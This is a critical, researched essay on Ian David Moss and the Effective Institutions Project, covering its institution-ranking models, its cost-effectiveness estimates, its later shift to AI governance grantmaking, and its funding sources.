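Helping institutions pursue their own preferences is a good idea only if the preferences are good. Rethink Priorities' *Disentangling improving institutional decision making*, a 2021 post that also appeared on the movement's forum, made this point by separating two kinds of work. Value-neutral work improves decision-making for whoever wants it, for example by developing better forecasting tools. Value-oriented work either changes an institution's aims or helps only institutions whose aims already serve the general good. The post offers a rough formula:

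benefit = value alignment × decision quality × other factors

When the first term is negative, raising the second makes things worse. A company that only wants to open giant factory farms will do more damage if it gets better at opening them. Value-neutral work could still do good overall if most institutions are benign, but someone would have to argue that they are.

Max Daniel, who assessed EIP's application for the EA Infrastructure Fund, was more pessimistic. He thought that in many cases nobody in the world could say whether improving a particular institution's decisions would do good or harm. He asked, for instance, how to weigh the effects of making the US Department of Defense more rational in forecasting AI progress. Daniel preferred people to specialise full-time in the institutions relevant to one problem, as researchers in AI governance had begun to do. He also worried that a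 mediocre group could absorb the movement's interest in the subject and crowd out a better one. Moss answered this last worry by saying that effective altruists are very good at criticism and that his group would listen to it. But criticism doesn't resolve the harder problem of choosing institutions when the critics can't tell whether improving them would do good or harm either.

In a 2021 forum comment, Moss himself listed four ways in which an attempt to improve an institution could backfire:

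- The reformers bring controversy or lack credibility, and so damage an effort that might have worked without them.
- They misjudge the organisation or carry out the plan badly. Moss had seen reforms that cost staff time to collect more information, which decision-makers then didn't use.
- A failed attempt crowds out a better one that would have come soon after.
- The institution does get better at making decisions, but uses the improvement for ends that harm everyone else.

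He thought all four risks were real but could be managed, mainly by proceeding carefully and working with people who know the institution well. That advice is sensible for the first three risks but weaker for the fourth, since the people who know an institution best often share its aims.

### The framework

In August 2021 the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) published *Which Institutions?*, a framework for choosing which institutions to try to improve. By then EIP no longer used the wording about effective altruism alignment. It wrote instead that an institution could produce better outcomes by adopting more altruistic goals or by getting better at achieving the goals it had. EIP measured outcomes by existential risk over the next 100 years and by wellbeing-adjusted life years (WELLBYs) over the next ten. A WELLBY is one point on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction, for one person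 for one year.

The framework contains two models. The specific-strategy model is for someone with a plan for a particular institution. They estimate how much good the plan would do, how long the effects would last and how much their involvement would raise the chance of success. They subtract the expected harm and compare the result with the cost.

EIP tried this on a ballot initiative in Zürich. In 2019, 70 per cent of voters backed a measure that roughly doubled the city's development aid to about $8 million a year and directed officials to consider cost-effectiveness. The campaign cost about $220,000, and its organisers had given it a 9 per cent chance of success while fundraising. EIP's median estimate was 1,600 WELLBYs for every $100,000 spent, compared with 400 for cash transfers to poor people and 4,000 for anti-malaria programmes. Even this unusually successful campaign therefore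 looked less cost-effective than malaria prevention at the median, though the estimate ranged from 40 to 10,000.

The generic-strategy model is for comparing many institutions before anyone has a plan. For existential risk, it multiplies three estimates:

potential gain = risk that depends on the institution × share that reform could remove × share that nobody else would remove anyway

EIP's worked example was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and food safety. At the top of its ranges, EIP put existential risk from pandemics at 3 per cent this century and supposed that the FDA could influence 5 per cent of that, or 0.15 percentage points. Food system collapse added 0.005 points and all other risks 0.016, for a total of 0.171. EIP guessed that reform could remove 60 per cent of this and that other reformers would achieve half of that improvement anyway. This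 left a potential gain of 0.171 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.05 percentage points.

That figure is a ceiling, and EIP thought the true figure was more likely between 0.0001 and 0.001 points. This range seems slightly too low on EIP's own assumptions, because its more plausible estimate of the FDA's total influence was 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 points, and 30 per cent of that is 0.003. The ceiling is still many times higher than 0.003. The generic model also leaves out accidental harm, because that depends on what the reformers do.

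### The landscape analysis

EIP then used the generic model to rank the world's institutions. Moss directed the project and was lead author of *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement*, which EIP published in 2022. The whole exercise took 250 to 300 hours.

The team began with a long list of 1,207 institutions, compiled from rankings of companies, foundations, universities and employers, plus government agencies and political parties. It checked which organisations' staff sat most often on 55 recent global commissions. It also asked 92 experts to name the most powerful institutions in the world, and 30 replied, including Carl Shulman, who had debated arts funding with Moss in 2016. About a third of the respondents had some connection to effective altruism or longtermism, the view that decisions today should give heavy weight to effects on the far future.

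From this the team chose a short list of 77 institutions but profiled only 41. More than half of the profiles were based on desk research by someone with no special knowledge of the institution, and none had been reviewed by several outside experts. Finally, the team used a spreadsheet with more than 1,700 variables to estimate the gain from a hypothetical, well-designed $100 million programme for each of the 41.

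Thirteen institutions reached the top ten on at least one measure:

| Both measures | Wellbeing over 10 years only | Existential risk over 100 years only |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Google | Alphabet |
| Chinese Communist Party Politburo | China's State Council | European Union |
| DeepMind | World Health Organization | US Congress |
| Meta | | |
| OpenAI | | |
| Executive Office of the US President | | |
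| US National Security Council | | |

Including OpenAI looks like a good choice in hindsight. It had only about 250 employees at the time and had not yet released ChatGPT. The overlap between the two measures surprised EIP, but it arose partly because the ten-year measure gave institutions credit for preparing for extreme scenarios, some of which were existential risks. When EIP left such scenarios out, the African Union scored highly. AI companies dominated the 100-year ranking because EIP used a database of risk estimates in which AI ranked far above other dangers. EIP acknowledged that the ranking would be inaccurate if the database had oversampled pessimists about AI.

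EIP's main conclusion was that the opportunities are concentrated in a few institutions, with about 70 per cent of the potential gain in the top ten of the 41. One commenter objected that EIP had modelled only institutions that people already thought powerful, so it could not know what it was missing elsewhere. Moss conceded that his confidence was "moderately low" and called the claim a working hypothesis, though he doubted that the share would fall below 55 per cent if the team modelled all 77. But the commenter had in mind bodies far outside the short list, such as university careers services and the small unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention.

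Others complained that the importance of these institutions was obvious and that the hard part was influencing them. EIP ranked Meta in the top ten even though its own profile of the company described leaders who treated outside pressure as a cost of doing business. Moss replied that the model already marked down institutions that seemed hard to influence, and mentioned that he shared seven LinkedIn connections with the White House chief of staff. Those connections made an introduction possible, but they don't show that EIP could change a president's decisions. The post listed some ideas, such as a unit for existential risks within the National Security Council, but EIP called them speculative and told readers not to treat the ranking as a recommendation to start work.

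### A hundred basis points per billion dollars

EIP put total existential risk over the next century at about 8 per cent. It estimated that good programmes at all 41 institutions could reduce this by up to 1.2 percentage points, or 120 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The top ten institutions account for about 70 per cent of that reduction, or 84 basis points. Ten programmes at $100 million each would cost $1 billion.

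A commenter rounded this to 100 basis points per $1 billion but wondered whether he had misread the spending. If EIP meant $100 million a year at each of ten institutions for a century, the total cost would be $100 billion and the return about 1 basis point per $1 billion, in line with other estimates he knew of. Moss confirmed the higher return. The model assumed a single commitment of $100 million to one institution, perhaps spread over several years, with effects counted over the next 100 years. On that reading, $100 million buys 10 basis points, or a one in 1,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The commenter called this "quite optimistic".

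The other 31 institutions share the remaining 36 basis points, so $100 million spent on one of them buys an average of just over 1 basis point, far below the overall average.

Moss warned readers to take the absolute numbers with a "super-extra-giant grain of salt". The team had built the model to compare institutions and had paid less attention to the totals. He stood by the 100 basis points only if the estimates for each institution were of the right order of magnitude. Those estimates were also close to upper bounds and left out accidental harm. The ranking could still be right despite large errors if they affected every institution equally. But the errors probably vary, which would make the ranking much less reliable, since a programme that goes wrong at an AI company or the Politburo could do far more damage than one at the World Health Organization.

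The ten-year estimates need the same caution. EIP thought the top ten programmes could produce between 900 million and 7 billion WELLBYs. For $1 billion, each WELLBY would cost between 14 cents and $1.11, compared with about $25 through anti-malaria charities. EIP therefore claimed that such work could be 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Moss at first kept the spreadsheet private because he feared people would share it without the caveats, but he released it when readers objected.

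### The Innovation Fund

In December 2022 the Effective Institutions Project announced a pilot grantmaking fund, the EIP Innovation Fund, and invited other donors to support the projects it recommended. Its staff had asked funders, advisers and experts for opportunities instead of holding an open call for proposals. They had found nearly 200 and completed preliminary evaluations of 45.

EIP's only firm requirement was that a project should lead at least one important institution to act differently. It also looked for projects that would matter a great deal if they worked and that had a clear theory of change, which Moss had also asked of arts funders ten years earlier. If an industry had a coordination problem, EIP would rather fund a negotiation between the main companies than fellowships to write journal articles about the problem. It hoped to divide its recommendations about equally among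 projects inside effective altruism, close to it and outside it.

EIP kept the 10-year and 100-year measures and treated them as equally important. It assessed the most promising candidates with the specific-strategy model, which does count accidental harm, and planned to be slightly risk-averse in this first round. This approach improved on the landscape analysis because staff were now judging actual plans.

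EIP aimed to decide on the grants by the end of January 2023. Its announcement named no recipients and said it might publish only some of its recommendations, because some grantees preferred to work out of public view. That is understandable in politically sensitive work, but without names or amounts, nobody outside EIP can tell whether two years of ranking institutions led to better grants.

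## AI governance and the Effective Institutions Project today, 2023–2026

By about 2024, EIP was putting most of its resources into AI. In a footnote to his 2016 post on effectiveness within any cause, Moss had written that a dramatic, imminent and undeniable threat to human existence could suddenly change people's priorities and unite humanity against a common enemy. He said some readers might expect unfriendly artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) to become such a threat in their lifetimes, but he thought this unlikely.

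The footnote doesn't show how dangerous he thought AI was, because a threat can be real and close without being undeniable, and people who disagree about whether it exists won't unite against it. A year later, he told Hessenius that he expected AI to do its damage mainly by destroying jobs.

### How far ahead to look

In March 2021, Moss explained his doubts about longtermism while answering questions on the movement's forum. He found it "kind of imperialist, or at least foolish" to try to determine outcomes for a far future we know almost nothing about. He also thought forecasters lacked good tools for estimating very improbable events. But he had no objection to longtermist work on AI or nuclear war, since those dangers are concrete within our own lifetimes. He would generally doubt that a project did more good than bed nets if the case for it relied on imagining life more than a few generations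 ahead.

A questioner asked Moss whether he would dismiss even a rough guess, such as a reasonable chance that each future generation will have 10 billion people living at least as well as people do now. He replied that if an action today would make a huge difference hundreds of generations from now, the case for it based on just the next 100 years should still be pretty strong. The only exceptions he could think of were defences against asteroids and similarly rare natural disasters.

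The questioner answered that the size of the future changes priorities. If humanity were certain to die out in 100 years, preventing extinction before then would be worth much less. If the alternative to extinction were a trillion years with a trillion happy beings alive in each, reducing AI risk would be extremely important. Most of the benefit of avoiding extinction comes after the first century, while bed nets do most of their predictable good within it.

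An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose bed nets do 100 units of good this century and little afterwards, while a project on AI risk does 60 units this century and an unknown amount later. Over 100 years, the AI project does well, as Moss expected, but bed nets do better. If later benefits also count and the AI project's exceed 40 units, the order reverses. The questioner was right that a 100-year limit can change the ranking, even if it rarely turns a good project into a bad one. Moss's doubts about what anyone can know still matter, because they apply to the size of those later benefits.

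He was happier with work, such as better forecasting or global governance, that prepares society for dangers nobody has identified yet. He called this work "completely reasonable" and saw a clear link between it and improving institutions.

EIP's later models partly avoided the dispute by estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years without estimating the value of the centuries after that. People with different views of the far future could therefore use the same estimate, though they would still disagree about how much to pay for a given reduction in risk.

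### Catastrophes and bed nets over ten years

Some time after March 2023, Moss went further on the EA Forum, writing that EIP's rough calculations suggested preventing global catastrophes was "tough to beat" for cost-effectiveness even over ten years. He argued that people assume global health is the best buy in the near term because a respected evaluator chose it from among causes with highly developed evidence. If donors don't require that a donation almost certainly does some good, he argued, many other options become competitive with bed nets. He added that this holds only for donors who are comfortable acting on very uncertain estimates of expected value, and that EIP had not yet included animal welfare.

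EIP's own figures from 2022 provide a test of the claim. On its optimistic estimate, spending $100 million at a leading institution cuts existential risk over the century by 0.1 percentage points. If a tenth of that reduction falls in the first ten years and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the spending saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If each of those people would otherwise have lived five more years of the decade at about 5 points of life satisfaction, that is 25 WELLBYs each, or 20 million in total. The cost is $5 per WELLBY, compared with about $25 for anti-malaria charities.

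So the claim holds on EIP's figures, but not by a large margin. If the programme were a fifth as effective, it would only tie with bed nets. On the more conventional estimate that a commenter had put to Moss, one basis point per $1 billion, each WELLBY would cost $500 and bed nets would be much more cost-effective. Including catastrophes that kill millions rather than everyone would help Moss's case, since they are probably more likely. The answer still depends on how much risk the money removes, the figure EIP knew least about.

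In another comment from about the same time, Moss asked someone to explain the practical difference between slowing AI down in general and pausing it. He didn't say which he favoured.

### Advising AI funders

In September 2023 EIP published *A Funder's Guide to AI Governance*. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups and their donors, cites the guide in its profile *Effective Institutions Project (EIP)*. The profile is useful for finding sources, but its claims are unreliable. It says EIP wants to improve decisions especially at left-of-centre philanthropies, yet the 13 institutions at the top of EIP's rankings included Amazon and the Chinese Politburo but no philanthropies. It also says EIP received $95,000 from effective altruism's funds in 2021, more than twice the true figure, probably because it added the second grant to the full amount of EIP's first request.

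Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, written around 2024, describes the programme more fully. EIP expected that governments and companies would settle many of the basic laws and norms for AI within a few years. It wanted powerful institutions to act early enough to give society time to agree on how to develop and use the technology. To that end, it commissioned reports on how particular bodies could respond better, including the US National Security Council, which it had ranked in its top ten. It also introduced AI companies to safety researchers and tried to build coalitions among the "factions" of people concerned about AI.

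This last aim fits a worry Moss expressed in 2021. He said that good ideas about institutions tend to catch on in one professional circle and stay there, and that effective altruists gave too little credit to outsiders who had worked on the subject for much longer.

Much of the programme was for donors. EIP listed three recent or planned projects:

- A workshop for AI funders, held with the forecasting platform Metaculus and a nonprofit called the AI Objectives Institute. The participants planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024.
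- A series of six learning sessions over a year for donors interested in AI, with Forward Global.
- Commissioned research on how the 2024 elections might affect American AI policy for the rest of the decade.

The workshop could have been very valuable, because a small change in how such donors give would be worth far more than EIP's whole budget. But the donors were going to give the money anyway, so the workshop's value depends on which grants they changed because of it. EIP reported only how much they planned to spend.

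EIP also worked with Metaculus on public forecasts. In October 2023, Metaculus opened a series of questions about important institutions, drawn from EIP's newsletter, *The Observatory*. The series has 11 questions and runs until 2030.

Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* named EIP as one of four promising organisations for donors, alongside the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Institute for Law and AI, and FAR AI. As far as Founders Pledge knew, nobody else was trying both to engage large mainstream donors and to connect the separate groups working on AI. This outside endorsement is useful, but Founders Pledge based it on EIP's potential and connections, and did not identify an institution that had acted differently because of EIP.

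### A core focus since 2021?

In the same account, EIP told donors that AI governance had been a core focus "since its founding in 2021", but the founding documents give a different impression. *Improving Institutional Decision-Making* (Moss, Green and Clayton, 2020) contrasted its new subject with "classic" causes such as AI safety and animal welfare. The main worked examples in the 2021 framework were a Zürich ballot measure on foreign aid and the US Food and Drug Administration. The Packard Foundation described its $300,000 grant as support for a "newly established global working group" that would build a community around institutional decision-making, and did not mention AI.

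AI mattered to EIP's analysis early on and shaped much of its 2022 ranking, in which OpenAI and DeepMind scored highly on both measures. EIP seems to have begun with institutions in general, found that many of the most important ones were building or regulating AI, and only then made AI its main work, from about 2023.

### Money and legal form

EIP was not a separate legal entity at first. Nine Muses Foundation hosted it and received the first Packard grant on its behalf, much as fiscal sponsors did for the New York dancemakers Moss had studied. By 2024 funders were paying Effective Institutions Project Inc., a separate tax-exempt charity. EIP's donation page on Every.org lists the new charity's tax number but still names Nine Muses as its host, presumably because nobody updated the wording.

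Open Philanthropy, a big grantmaker close to effective altruism, made the largest grant with a stated AI purpose. It paid for fundraising, advice to philanthropists, research and outreach on AI governance. The Packard Foundation's *Effective Institutions Project Inc* lists two later grants under democracy, rights and governance. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a good deal of AI safety work, gave to the project through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises panels of evaluators to advise him.

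| Funder | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $400,000 over two years | AI governance |
| Packard Foundation | 2024 | $150,000 | Revitalizing American Governance project |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $210,000 | General support |
| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $150,000 | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $20,000, plus up to $358,000 in matching money | General support |

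The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that EIP received a $210,000 advance before Tallinn's evaluators finished. The evaluators then recommended only $145,000, all of it from the three on the "Freedom Track", while the six on the main track recommended nothing.

In 2025 the recommendation rose to $378,000, and the Freedom Track again supplied nearly all of it. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) classes $358,000 of this as a pledge that EIP could claim only by raising money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted such pledges also got a scoring boost, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the evaluators thought better of EIP.

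Impala, a database of American nonprofits, gives EIP's 2024 revenue as $1.7 million and its expenses as $727,900. Net assets were $1.3 million, enough for about 21 months at that rate of spending. Even with Open Philanthropy's two-year grant counted in full, the 2024 grants in the table add up to $760,000, less than half the year's revenue. The largest single grant that year was over $610,000, which doesn't match any grant in the table. It may have come from an unnamed donor, or from an intermediary that combined several people's gifts.

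Impala lists Moss, Gaia Dempsey and John Abodeely as EIP's board members, and the Laidir Foundation among its funders in 2025. According to InfluenceWatch, which cites his LinkedIn profile, Moss had advised that foundation since January 2023. If so, one of EIP's funders was also a client of its leader. That would not be improper, but it would make the grant weaker evidence of what outsiders think of EIP.

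### Recommending other people's grants

In May 2025 EIP took on a larger role in distributing money, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) agreed to share its applications so that projects could apply to both organisations with one form. EIP would judge the applications by its own criteria and expected to recommend between $5 million and $15 million in grants that year. It was open to proposals on global health, peace and security, democracy, and state capacity, but its main concern was AI risk.

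Even $5 million, the low end of that range, is nearly seven times what EIP spent in 2024. The arrangement also spared EIP from searching for projects itself, as it had when it started its Innovation Fund. However, the $5–15 million was a forecast, and the agreement did not require EIP to publish its recommendations.

EIP also hosts the Foundation Layer Fund, which Tyler John, its Senior AI Program Officer, manages. The strategy is John's and comes from *The Foundation Layer*, a guide to philanthropy for the arrival of AGI. As Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* explains, the money goes to five areas:

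1. **Alignment science**, to make AI reliably follow instructions.
2. **Nonproliferation and verification**, meaning technology that stops dangerous capabilities from spreading and checks whether countries are keeping to treaties.
3. **Defence against pandemics** that someone might cause with the help of AI.
4. **Preventing concentration of power**, through audits of AI models, human oversight of advanced AI, AI tools that help people coordinate, and the design of economic mechanisms.
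5. **Talent and infrastructure** for the other four.

The first area needs the fourth because an AI that reliably follows instructions is safer in one way but also gives more power to whoever issues them. Rethink Priorities raised the same problem about institutions in 2021. John's plan at least funds work on both sides of the problem.

The fund also departs from EIP's original idea. In 2022, EIP's only firm requirement for a grant was that it lead an important institution to act differently. Alignment research or pandemic defences may eventually do that, but they can also succeed as technology without any institution making better decisions.

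### Moss's role and the quarter-billion-dollar claim

In November 2025, the Skoll Foundation's online biography *Ian David Moss* listed him as CEO of EIP. It describes him as a strategist, philanthropic adviser and social entrepreneur who lives in New York and has worked with dozens of foundations and philanthropic families. It credits his work with guiding over $250 million in grants and other spending.

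His biographies from 2016 onwards had put the figure at nearly $100 million, counting only grants. Some of the increase plausibly comes from three sources. The Democracy Fund was giving nearly $40 million a year when Moss recommended changes to its approval process, the Landslide Coalition moved or influenced about $1.4 million, and EIP expected to recommend up to $15 million to SFF's applicants. Adding these to the original $100 million gives about $156 million, or about $196 million with a second year of Democracy Fund grants.

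The rest may well have come from private clients. But Moss or EIP supplied nearly all of these figures, and the total depends heavily on what counts as guiding, since improving a foundation's approval process is very different from choosing its grants. If advising a funder counted, the participants in EIP's 2024 workshop alone could have accounted for a quarter of a billion dollars.
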